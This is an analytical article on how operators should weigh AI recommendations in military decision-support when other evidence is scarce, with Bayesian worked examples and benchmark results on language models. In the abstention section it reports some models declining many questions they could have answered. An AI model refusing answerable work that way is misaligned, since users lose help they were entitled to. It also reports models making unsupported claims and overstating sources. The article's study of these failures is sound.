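# Machine recommendations as fallback evidence in military decision-support systems

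## What is fallback evidence in a military decision-support system?

A military decision-support system is software that processes data to help a person decide, and leaves the decision to that person. Some only organise information. Others recommend an answer, and sometimes that recommendation is nearly all the evidence the user has. Suppose an operator at an air-defence console sees a radar track approaching the base she has to protect, and the software has labelled it "hostile". She calls the aircraft by radio and gets no reply. She has about a minute to decide whether to fire before it is close enough to attack.

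A recommendation is fallback evidence when the user relies on it because other information is missing, late or impossible to check. For example, an operator bases her decision mostly on the software's label for an aircraft when no friendly pilot can fly up and look and nobody answers from the cockpit. The term describes the situation and implies nothing about the recommendation's quality, since the software may well be right about the aircraft. The operator lacks independent evidence, meaning information whose errors are unrelated to those of the recommendation. A second screen fed by the same radar would not help much, because a false radar return that misled the software would appear there too.

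### Showing data and recommending

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish three functions of decision-support systems. A system can describe, for instance by filtering and flagging relevant information; predict, for instance by forecasting enemy troop movements; and recommend, by nominating targets or proposing a course of action. One system may do any or all of these. In each case a person has to interpret the output and act on it before it can do harm, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some equipment can work either way. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which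 the system engages automatically.

For the operator with a minute to decide, the most important thing is whether she sees data or a recommendation. Speed, altitude, heading and the lack of a transponder reply are data, which she can judge for herself. "Hostile" is a conclusion the software has drawn from such data. If she sees only the conclusion, she cannot tell whether it rests on the aircraft's speed, which she might discount because business jets are fast too, or on a radar emission that only an enemy fighter would produce. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, lists providing information instead of a recommendation among the design choices that may reduce over-reliance.

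The distinction is harder to maintain in practice than in theory. Blanchard and Bruun point out that even a system that only ranks potential targets influences which ones the user looks at. Users can also treat the absence of a mark as a recommendation. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The designers meant the marks only as prompts to look closer, not as diagnostic evidence, but the people reading the X-rays seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance that a patient was healthy. An air-defence operator could likewise infer that any track the display leaves unhighlighted is safe, although nobody designed the display to indicate that.

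### From decision trees to language models

Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technologies grouped under "military AI", reports that early systems relied on intricate decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of questions that experts have written in advance, such as whether an aircraft answers the transponder signal, is inside a civil air corridor, or is descending. Developers gradually built more specialist knowledge into these trees. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules by formal logic, belong to the same family. An operator who doubted such a program's answer could, at least in principle, trace it back through the branches to the question that decided it.

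Machine learning replaced much of the rule-writing with training on large volumes of data, from which a model picks up patterns that nobody has spelled out. Wood and colleagues describe models that recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, and others that sift radar, audio, telephone calls and social-media posts. Large language models came last, and companies advertise them for drafting briefings and explaining a situation in ordinary prose. Blanchard and Bruun report that one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a given target. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the risks of these tools, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that current systems rely in part on commercial general-purpose models, including Anthropic's Claude, which is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System.

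Each of these steps let the software use more kinds of data, but made it harder for the user to retrace how the data led to a conclusion. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry particularly about systems that combine several analytical steps into one recommendation, because operators then verify less. Newer systems can, however, give users much more to check than the word "hostile". In the memo's worked example, the software presents analysts with a ranked target list that includes sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for every entry. This information helps only users who have time to check it, and a confidence level produced by the same model is not independent evidence.

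### Four ways to run short of information

The operator may lack other evidence because nobody collected it, and she cannot get it in the next minute. Perhaps no other sensor covers that stretch of sky, the aircraft's transponder is off, and no observer is near enough to see it.

In other cases the information exists but cannot reach her. A neighbouring unit may have identified the aircraft as an airliner ten minutes ago, but jamming has since cut the data link between them. Or the identification may be on a classified network that her console isn't connected to. A better link or a different sharing rule would have solved these problems, whereas only another sensor would have helped in the first case, where nobody had the information.

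Information can also arrive and go unread for lack of time. Blanchard and Bruun explain that decision-support systems exist partly to spare analysts from interpreting more data than humans can. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo, an analyst has picked a target and asked the system for strike options when new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The system returns one with a larger blast radius, and the officers have to weigh the risk that the target escapes against the risk to people nearby. The intercepts and satellite images behind the nomination may all be in the file, but nobody is going to reread them at this point. The armed forces create some of this haste themselves, since the same systems speed up the whole process of finding and striking targets.

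Sometimes other evidence is missing because the user has not looked for it. An operator with twenty seconds to spare might leave a schedule of civil flights unopened, though it is one click away, because the screen already shows "hostile". *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek out other diagnostic information. The user creates the gap in evidence here, and the recommendation is one of its causes, whereas when a sensor is blind or a link is down, the gap exists before the recommendation fills it.

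An investigator who sees only the outcome may find these cases hard to tell apart, because the label decided the matter in all of them. It is especially hard to distinguish an operator who had no time to look from one who had time but did not look. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe users who have learned from experience that areas without a prompt rarely contain anything. When these users cannot examine everything, they cut short their search of the unprompted areas, which is a reasonable policy even though it will make them miss some targets. The same review cites an argument by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators under heavy workload knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other tasks. Whether an operator who did not look was careless therefore depends on how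 long looking would have taken and what else she would have had to neglect.

### Following the machine too much or too little

Reliance is how often a user follows the recommendation, whether or not it is right. An operator who accepts the software's label on 45 of 50 tracks has a reliance of 90%. The figure alone does not show whether she trusts the software too much. If the software was right about 48 of the 50, she overruled it at least three times when it was correct. This broad definition covers two behaviors that some researchers separate. Alberdi and colleagues, following the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer, use "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" only for doing nothing because no warning came.

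Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An operator shows it if she watches the track climb steadily along a civil airway at an airliner's speed, knows that the software often mislabels airliners, and still fires because of the software's label. An early definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, reproduced in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition makes the failure to look for information central to automation bias.

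Automation bias can produce two sorts of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the US Army's use of Patriot as its military case. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. In an example from Alberdi and colleagues, software that highlights targets on a radar screen misses one, and an experienced operator then misses it too, though he would have caught it unaided.

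Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice when following it would give better results. Kahn and colleagues describe a harmful bias against the automation in a case involving AEGIS, the US Navy's ship-borne combat system. According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a paper on automated aids for that task, people working with a good aid typically do better than they would alone but worse than the aid would alone. One possible reason is that some users trust the aid too little.

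These definitions fit awkwardly with fallback evidence. Skitka and colleagues reserved "commission error" for following the machine against more valid indicators. Their experiments always provided such indicators, and participants knew that the automated aid could fail and that the other instruments were fully reliable. An operator with a silent radio and one label on her screen has no better instrument to ignore. If she fires and the label was wrong, she has made a commission error in the broad sense, since she acted on a wrong recommendation, but she was not necessarily biased. Following the label may have been her best policy, depending on how often such labels are right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

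### Does missing information cause over-reliance?

Researchers report finding that people rely more on a machine when they have little other evidence. The 2009 review by Alberdi and colleagues includes a diagram of the causes of omission errors, two of which are high uncertainty and the absence of other, more reliable sources. They write that operators under such conditions may rely on computer support more than they normally would, even if they do not trust it. Goddard and colleagues name workload, task complexity and time pressure as factors in automation bias. Their claim overlaps with this one but concerns the strain on the user more than the supply of evidence.

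Alberdi and colleagues support their claim about missing sources with their 2004 mammography study. Twenty film readers examined 60 sets of breast X-rays with the software's marks available. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the researchers had chosen these so that the software missed 20, by marking either nothing or the wrong place. The readers sent only 52% of the cancers for further tests. This was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to examine the same films without the software, and those readers caught 68%. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Without those six, the figures were 61% with the software and 73% without it, and the gap was widest where the software had marked nothing, at 33% against 54%.

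That is decent evidence that faulty output can make experts worse. The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. But the group with the software included twelve radiologists, compared with six in the group without it, so a difference in formal qualifications probably does not explain the result.

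The study is weak support for the claim about missing information. Both groups had the same films, and nobody varied how much other evidence a reader could consult. The link to scarcity is an analogy, in that a faint tumour leaves the reader unsure much as a blind sensor would. It is also plausible that the readers followed the software because it had worked well for them before, rather than because they lacked other evidence. All twenty readers in Alberdi and colleagues' first group had used it in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third of the cancers or somewhat fewer, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those thought that the share of missed cancers had stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to hold the software's record constant and change only what else the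 user can see.

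## How much should a recommendation count when there is little else?

To say that somebody relies on a machine too much, one has to know how much reliance would have been right. For the operator with a minute to decide about a track, Bayes' rule gives the answer. It needs two numbers. The base rate is the share of cases that are of a given kind before anyone considers the evidence, such as the share of aircraft in her sector that are hostile. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When she works in odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

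odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 are the same thing as a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%.

### One flag

Suppose the software flags 90% of hostile aircraft and 10% of all others. A hostile aircraft is then nine times as likely to be flagged as any other, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. If 5% of the aircraft in the sector are hostile, the odds that a given aircraft is hostile start at 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. Counting aircraft gives the same result. Of 1,000 aircraft, 50 are hostile, and the software flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950, so 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

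This software classifies about 90% of all aircraft correctly, yet two thirds of its flags are wrong because harmless aircraft far outnumber hostile ones. If half the aircraft were hostile, a flagged aircraft would have a 90% chance of being hostile. An operator who knows only that the software is "90% accurate" therefore can't tell how likely a flagged aircraft is to be hostile.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked through this arithmetic for air defence at the US Institute for Defense Analyses. He expects intelligence staff to estimate the base rate before the battle, but it can change quickly. He suggests that 99% of unidentified aircraft might be friendly after several days of a successful air campaign. A flag would then be much weaker evidence than on the first day, even with the same software.

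He thinks the accuracy figures are harder to get. A sensor's performance varies with range, altitude and viewing angle, and he doubts anyone will measure it under all the conditions that matter, so a panel of experts may have to estimate the figures. A likelihood ratio of 9 may therefore be an educated guess, and it may be too high on a day when the software's inputs are poor.

### Adding a radio call

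Suppose the operator now calls the aircraft by radio, and that 80% of hostile aircraft and 20% of others fail to answer. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 9:19 to 36:19, a probability of about 65%. A reply has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and lowers the probability to about 11%.

| What the operator has | If 5% of aircraft are hostile | If 50% are hostile |
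|---|---|---|
| No flag and no radio call | 0.6% | 10% |
| A flag only | 32% | 90% |
| A flag, and the pilot is silent | 65% | 97% |
| A flag, and the pilot answers | 11% | 69% |

If her radio is broken, the flag is the only evidence she has about this particular aircraft. On a logarithmic scale, where pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying, the flag supplies 61% of the total when the pilot is silent and 100% when she cannot call. Its likelihood ratio is 9 in both cases, because a broken radio doesn't make the software any better at telling bombers from airliners. She should still think the aircraft 32% likely to be hostile. It would be a mistake to feel surer than that because the flag is all she has, or to ignore the flag because nothing confirms it, since 32% is still more than six times the base rate.

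Mediocre sources can together give a good identification if their errors are unrelated. Ralston adds three unexceptional sources to a hypothetical suite of four. When he sets each suite to identify half of all hostile aircraft, the suite of four mislabels about 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile, and the suite of seven mislabels about 0.2%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The operator may also notice on her radar display that the aircraft is descending towards the base. Suppose that a descent, taken alone, also has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the software flagged the aircraft largely because of that descent, nearly every track it flags will be descending, whether hostile or not. Once she has seen the flag, the descent adds almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 32%. Multiplying by 4 again would raise it to 65% by counting the same radar measurement twice.

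She needs to know how much more common the cue is among flagged hostile aircraft than among flagged harmless ones. With partial overlap, the result falls in between. For example, if 90% of flagged hostile aircraft and 60% of flagged harmless aircraft were descending, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 and the probability would rise to about 42%.

Overlap is harder to spot when the evidence comes from another unit. Ralston warns that identifications on a command network may reflect earlier observations with a sensor much like the local one. In the worst case, a neighbouring battery has passed on the flag from the operator's own software. If she takes it for a second opinion and multiplies the odds by 9 again, she will think the aircraft is 81% likely to be hostile, when the right figure is still 32%. Ralston's formulas assume that the overlap between sensors is negligible, and he lists partial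 overlap as a subject for further research.

### Firing, holding fire or looking further

Whether to fire depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the 32% probability of hostility. If the operator had to choose at once, she would minimize expected harm by firing only when the odds of hostility exceed the harm of wrongly firing divided by the harm of wrongly holding fire. At odds of 9 to 19, she should fire only if wrongly holding fire is more than about twice as harmful as wrongly firing.

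The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report to the US Congress on friendly fire, shows how much the rule for unidentified aircraft can depend on the harm of missing an enemy relative to the harm of shooting down a friend. In hostilities, the US Navy assumes that an aircraft approaching a carrier is hostile unless it can show otherwise, because a single attacker that reaches the carrier can put it out of action for a long time. Fighter pilots defending a large area assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they have positive evidence against it, because an intruder they let through will face missiles or guns later. Shooting down a friend is equally bad in both cases, but missing an enemy is much worse near a carrier.

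Ralston's made-up example, by contrast, shows that even unanimous evidence can be too weak to act on. He sets the harms so that labelling an aircraft "hostile" requires a probability of roughly 90%. His four sources are an electronic friend-or-foe query, a visual observer, a sensor that recognises aircraft types and a data network. If all four indicate an enemy, the combined likelihood ratio is 270. That is more than enough to meet the threshold when 90% of aircraft are friendly. When 99% are friendly, the probability that the aircraft is hostile is only 73%, and the best rule is never to engage on the basis of these sources.

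Often the operator can also wait or look further. Suppose that wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally harmful. Of every 1,000 aircraft, 140 are flagged. If she fires on all 140 she makes 95 mistakes, and if she always holds fire she makes 45. If she calls each one and fires only on those that don't answer, she wrongly spares 9 hostile aircraft and wrongly fires on 19 others, a total of 28 mistakes. That is 17 fewer than if she always holds fire, so she should call unless the delay does, on average, more than about an eighth as much harm as a mistake.

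Looking for more evidence is worthwhile only if it could change what she does. If wrongly firing is five times as harmful as wrongly holding fire, she should fire only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile is at least 83%. Radio silence would raise the probability to only 65%, so the call by itself cannot change her decision, though silence plus another independent cue of the same strength would raise it to 88%. If wrongly holding fire is ten times as harmful, she should fire at anything above 9%. Even a reply from the cockpit would leave the probability at 11%, so she should still fire. This result is rather alarming, and it shows how much depends on the ratio of harms, which Ralston says will rest heavily on commanders' subjective judgement.

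Delay can do more than put the operator at risk. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* lists disruption to tempo among the consequences of poor identification, because forces that cannot identify a contact with enough confidence may have to pause. It also notes that accidental harm to civilians can undo efforts to win over a population and can sometimes be illegal. A single ratio of harms captures neither point well. Still, people sometimes fire when they could have waited. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in many friendly-fire incidents of the 1991 Gulf War, the shooter engaged quickly despite being in no imminent danger.

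### What "unknown" means

A combat identification system helps a soldier or crew tell friend from foe, often by sending a signal that friendly equipment answers. If no answer comes, the system reports "unknown". The Office of Technology Assessment says a reply is positive evidence of a friend, but the lack of one is not positive evidence of an enemy. This is sound as a warning, but a missing reply still carries information, and how much depends on how reliably friends answer.

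Suppose that 80% of contacts are friendly and that only friendly units can send the identifying reply. If 99% of friendly units answer, then out of 1,000 contacts, 8 friends and all 200 others show up as "unknown", so 4% of the unknowns are friends. Now suppose that only 80% of friendly units answer, perhaps because some transponders are broken or badly mounted. The unknowns then include 160 friends and the same 200 others, so 44% are friends. The display shows the same word in both cases, but a soldier who fires on an "unknown" is more than eleven times as likely to be shooting at a friend in the second.

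Coalitions can easily end up in the second situation. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that identification technology might be too secret to give to allies who join at short notice, as several did in the Gulf War. An allied tank without the equipment can't reply to an identification signal, even though it is friendly.

A contact that is not a friend may be a civilian. If half of the 200 contacts that are not friends are civilian vehicles, an unknown contact is an enemy 48% of the time when friends answer reliably and 28% of the time when they answer poorly. Soldiers can't infer the share of friends who answer or the likely mix of contacts from the word "unknown", so whoever trains them on such a system has to tell them both.

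### Following too often and following at the wrong times

Bayes' rule sets a standard for one decision. For judging an operator over many decisions, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that she follows the machine when its recommendation differs from her own. This is narrower than the share of all recommendations she accepts, because it excludes cases where she would have made the same choice anyway. The paper then compares her with a perfectly rational person who sees the same information and must also choose between the machine's recommendation and the operator's.

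In a hypothetical example, the operator and the software disagree on 100 tracks. The radar picture is clean on 60 of them, and the software is right on 54 of those. The other 40 are in heavy clutter, where the software is right on 16 and the operator on 24. Always following the software gives 70 correct decisions, and always overruling it gives 30. Guo and colleagues call the better of these, 70, the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is 78, which the operator would reach by following the software on clean tracks and overruling it in clutter. She would then follow it on 60 of the 100 tracks, so the appropriate level of reliance is 60%.

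Suppose she follows the software on 80 tracks and is right on 66. If she had chosen the best 80 tracks on which to follow it, she would have been right on 74. Of the 12 correct decisions she has lost relative to the benchmark, 4 come from following too often, which the framework calls reliance loss. The other 8 come from following on the wrong tracks, which it calls discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, 8 tracks here, to compare different experiments.

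Telling this operator to trust the software less would recover at most 4 decisions, but teaching her to recognise clutter could recover more. Guo and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Most of the participants' loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. The original researchers had suggested that explanations made people over-rely on the AI, and participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this caused very little of the loss.

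The definition also fits fallback evidence better than a count of errors would, because it grades a decision by what the operator could know at the time. However, the framework assumes that she has her own prediction before she consults the machine. In the extreme case, she has only the base rate and cannot tell good flags from bad ones, so she can only act on all of them or none. If 5% of aircraft are hostile and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, she should act on none, even though the software is right about 90% of aircraft.

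### How experts combine a machine's prediction with their own

People don't do this arithmetic in their heads, so we need to know how far their judgement departs from it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays of past patients. The study was medical rather than military, the radiologists had no time limit, and no patient's treatment depended on the result. But they were experts who had to weigh a machine's prediction against their own evidence.

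In one experiment, radiologists assessed X-rays either alone or with an AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored their answers against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The AI, using only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to them but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

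Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing benefit to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight Bayes' rule would give it. If the air-defence operator did the same, she would treat a likelihood ratio of 9 as about 1.8, and her probability for the flagged aircraft would be under 9% instead of 32%. Second, the radiologists treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

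Double counting can explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse. A radiologist who has already noticed a shadow may take the AI's 30% prediction as further evidence of disease, when it should make her less worried about the shadow. Consistent with this, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. Underweighting wastes good advice, but it cannot explain the worse diagnoses, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

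The AI's predictions helped when radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were confident that a disease was absent. This is the result most relevant to fallback evidence, and it suggests that a recommendation is most useful to people whose own evidence is weak. It may not apply to an operator with a blind sensor, because an unsure radiologist still had an X-ray in front of her and the operator may have nothing comparable. With no reading of her own, the operator could hardly double count, but she could still give the recommendation too little or too much weight.

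## How good is the recommendation when the machine also lacks information?

The likelihood ratio of 9 in the air-defence example depended on the software having good inputs. But jamming that clutters the operator's radar display also corrupts the track that the software classifies. Cloud obscures the image for both the analyst and the image-recognition model that uses the same camera. If an enemy fakes a signal, or a database is years out of date, the person and the program both receive wrong information. The operator may therefore depend on the label most in the conditions that make it least reliable.

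Suppose jamming cuts the share of hostile aircraft that the software flags from 90% to 60%, and raises the share of other aircraft it flags from 10% to 30%. The likelihood ratio of a flag then falls from 9 to 2. If 50 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, the software now flags 30 of those and 285 of the rest, so only about 10% of flagged aircraft are hostile, down from 32%. Among unflagged aircraft, the hostile share rises from 0.6% to about 3%.

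The operator might notice that the number of flags has more than doubled, from 140 to 315. But the software would also produce about 315 flags if it were working normally during a real raid in which 27% of the aircraft were hostile, and 77% of those flags would be correct. She therefore needs some other sign to tell whether the inputs have gone bad.

The jamming may be such a sign, and it is also some evidence of an attack. If it raises the base rate to 20%, a weak flag brings the probability to 33%, about what a good flag gave in quiet conditions, but most of the evidence then comes from the jamming. Her radio call may no longer help, because if the jamming stops every pilot from answering, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 4.

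Losing a connection can also leave the user with a weaker model. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6, which needs a connection to a data centre, scored 0.84. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 0.17 and 0.22 and took about half a minute per decision. Two of those three date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a unit that loses its connection will probably still have to use a weaker model.

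ARI, an American advocacy group, makes a similar point about autonomous weapons in a 2026 policy paper. It argues that the strongest argument for letting a machine continue alone is that its communications have been cut off, but that this also means losing the human who might catch its mistakes.

### How poor inputs become a confident label

Many classifiers have to pick a label from a fixed list. If a neural network's only labels are "fighter", "airliner" and "helicopter", it will label a new type of drone as one of the three. The network gives each label a score, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give "fighter" about 94%. So do scores of −6, −9 and −10, because only the differences between the scores matter. The percentage therefore shows how much better "fighter" fits than the other two labels, and it can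 be high even for an aircraft that fits none of them well.

One remedy is to reject any object whose best label gets a low percentage. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of how models cope with unfamiliar inputs, points out that this assumes unknown objects will score low. According to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), they often don't if they resemble something familiar. A threshold may therefore catch a weather balloon but miss a cargo drone that flies like a cruise missile. Zhao and colleagues propose slightly changing the model's parameters several times and treating an object as suspect if its label keeps changing.

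Missing inputs cause trouble before the classifier runs. A program that expects a value in every field must fill the blank ones, and its designers may have chosen zero, an average or the last known value. Suppose jamming prevents the system from querying an aircraft's transponder, and the software records "no reply". The lack of a reply then counts against the aircraft, even though its transponder never received the query.

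In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed such errors when they gave twelve recent AI models raw satellite archives and asked how the land had changed. The snow record has gaps because there is no sunlight during the polar night. Some runs filled the gaps with snow and others counted the dark days as free of snow, though the archive supported neither choice.

An outdated record is like a default value, except that it was once true. If 10% of the buildings in a city change use each year, a five-year-old entry has a 59% chance of still being right. The software may be 99% sure that the building in today's image is the one in its database, but that figure doesn't measure whether the entry is still correct about who uses the building. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can pass directly into decisions to use force. In the air-defence case, the software might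 be using yesterday's map of civil air corridors. An airliner that controllers rerouted this morning would appear to be outside its corridor, which the software counts as suspicious.

A model can err even on fresh and complete inputs if they differ from its training data. ARI reports that the image-recognition part of Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in surveillance imagery, at first had representative training data only from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the Americans used it to track refugee movements in Ukraine in 2022, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI concludes that neither the operator nor the system can flag such failures in real time. That seems too strong, since people noticed the failure in this case. However, they were tracking refugees and could compare the output with the images, which an operator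 who has one minute and sees only a label cannot do.

Deception and sensor faults are harder to notice because the false data look normal. Zhang and colleagues imitated a fault by altering one satellite's data, in most cases scaling its readings by up to 20% from 2018 onward. They left the other satellites' data unchanged, so comparing satellites would have exposed every alteration. The models got 107 of 200 cases wrong with the altered data, although they had reliably answered all 200 correctly with the original data. When the researchers instead removed 5% of the clear images at random, only 12% of answers changed. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol noted that a second satellite's readings differed from the altered ones but still reported that the vegetation had declined. The models blamed the instrument in only 3.5% of the wrong runs. An enemy's false signal poses much the same problem, but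 the enemy will also try to fool the other sensors.

A confidence score could warn the user of all this if it fell when accuracy fell. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, some questions needed only a calculation from recorded values, while others required the model to map a change from images, which was harder. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was 13.5 percentage points lower on the mapping questions, and its stated confidence was 11 points lower, a fairly close match. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 25.7 points lower, but its confidence was only 3 points lower. An air-defence operator would hardly react to a drop from 90% to 87%.

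### Language models and gaps in the record

A classifier that lacks information still produces one of a few labels, while a language model in the same position can produce a whole paragraph. If an analyst asks which unit occupies a site, the model can give a designation and a date of arrival even though the files mention neither.

Models used to be poor at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and found that extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical questions with missing information. The best performer, GPT-4o, chose "insufficient information" in 38% of cases. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and these results no longer describe the leading models.

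Zhang and colleagues included 12 questions about periods with too few clear satellite images to support any conclusion. Each of the twelve models attempted each question three times, for 36 runs per model, and ten of them answered "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 runs. The table compares this with how often some of the models gave the same answer when the images were good enough to show what had happened on the ground, such as whether a forest had burned.

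| Model | Abstained when the evidence was insufficient | Abstained when it was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 of 36 | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0% |

A user who wants a fallback needs to look at both columns. GPT-6 Astra never invented an answer to the 12 questions, but it also declined many questions that it could have answered. It and two related models abstained most on questions that required a map, usually after two or three steps and without looking at an image. When they did answer those questions, they were right at least 85% of the time. An operator with no other source would miss a lot of good advice because of these abstentions.

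Leaderboards show a similar trade-off for questions that models answer from memory. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked GPT-5.5 first on one test for the share of questions it got right, at 57%, but third when wrong answers were penalised. By September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of invented answers, at 1%. Seldom guessing is not enough to make a model of that size a good source of facts.

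The satellite result may make the models look better than they are. The test had only twelve questions, the missing information was obvious, and every answer form accepted "insufficient evidence". Intelligence files more often contain part of an answer. *CLADE* (2026) tested small models with reference pages that either omitted the answer or named only the broader family it belongs to. Qwen2.5-7B abstained in 84% of cases when the page contained nothing relevant and in 55% when it named the family. Two other models showed drops of a similar size, and many of the extra answers were wrong. By analogy, a model might abstain when it has no report but name a particular missile system when a report mentions "an air-defence vehicle".

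Instructions can greatly reduce the unsupported claims a model makes when it lacks information. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two models three-part questions and supplied reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short, these figures fell to 0% and 6%.

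The remaining errors were subtler. The models tended to overstate the source, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. With a stricter model as judge, Mohammadi found unsupported additions of this kind in 17% and 19% of the covered parts. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, and neither model is among the strongest. Still, such errors could matter in targeting. If "most vehicles at the site are military" becomes "the vehicles at the site are military", the report leaves out the civilian vehicles.

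A model that abstains can still give false information in the rest of its answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that do not exist. Of the 64 answers in which the models correctly declined, 11 contained false or invented statements about related things.

The nearest military evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who deleted sentences from their scenarios. Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% of the sentences deleted, to 0.74 with 40% and to 0.52 with 60%. Replacing 40% of the details with contradictory reports lowered the score more than deleting them did, to 0.48. With little information, the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. When the remaining text included troop numbers but not the terrain or nearby civilians, they often just compared troop numbers.

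It is unclear how much of this drop is due to the models. If the deleted sentence described a target, even an expert human planner would lose points for not finding it. Measuring the models' share would require scores from human planners who had read the same shortened briefs. Models also earned no credit for pointing out that a brief was incomplete, and the observation about caution is qualitative. All three AI judges were among the nine models tested. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was one of the nine. The pattern is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

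*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, sets a more demanding standard for finished intelligence. Every claim should be traceable to a source, confidence should be calibrated, and disagreements between sources should be visible. None of the studies it covers showed a language-model system fully meeting that standard.

### When the machine still has the best evidence

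A machine can lose some of its inputs and still have more evidence than the user. Suppose it has five independent cues, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Any one of them would raise the probability that an aircraft is hostile from 5% to about 9%, and a busy operator might reasonably ignore it. Together they have a likelihood ratio of about 19 and raise the probability to about 50%. If jamming removes three of the five, the other two still raise it to about 15%. These figures hold only if the software leaves out the missing cues instead of filling them with defaults, and if the cues don't share a source of error.

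Commercial systems combine sources on this scale. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social-media posts. Much of what the public knows about MetaConstellation's abilities comes from Palantir.

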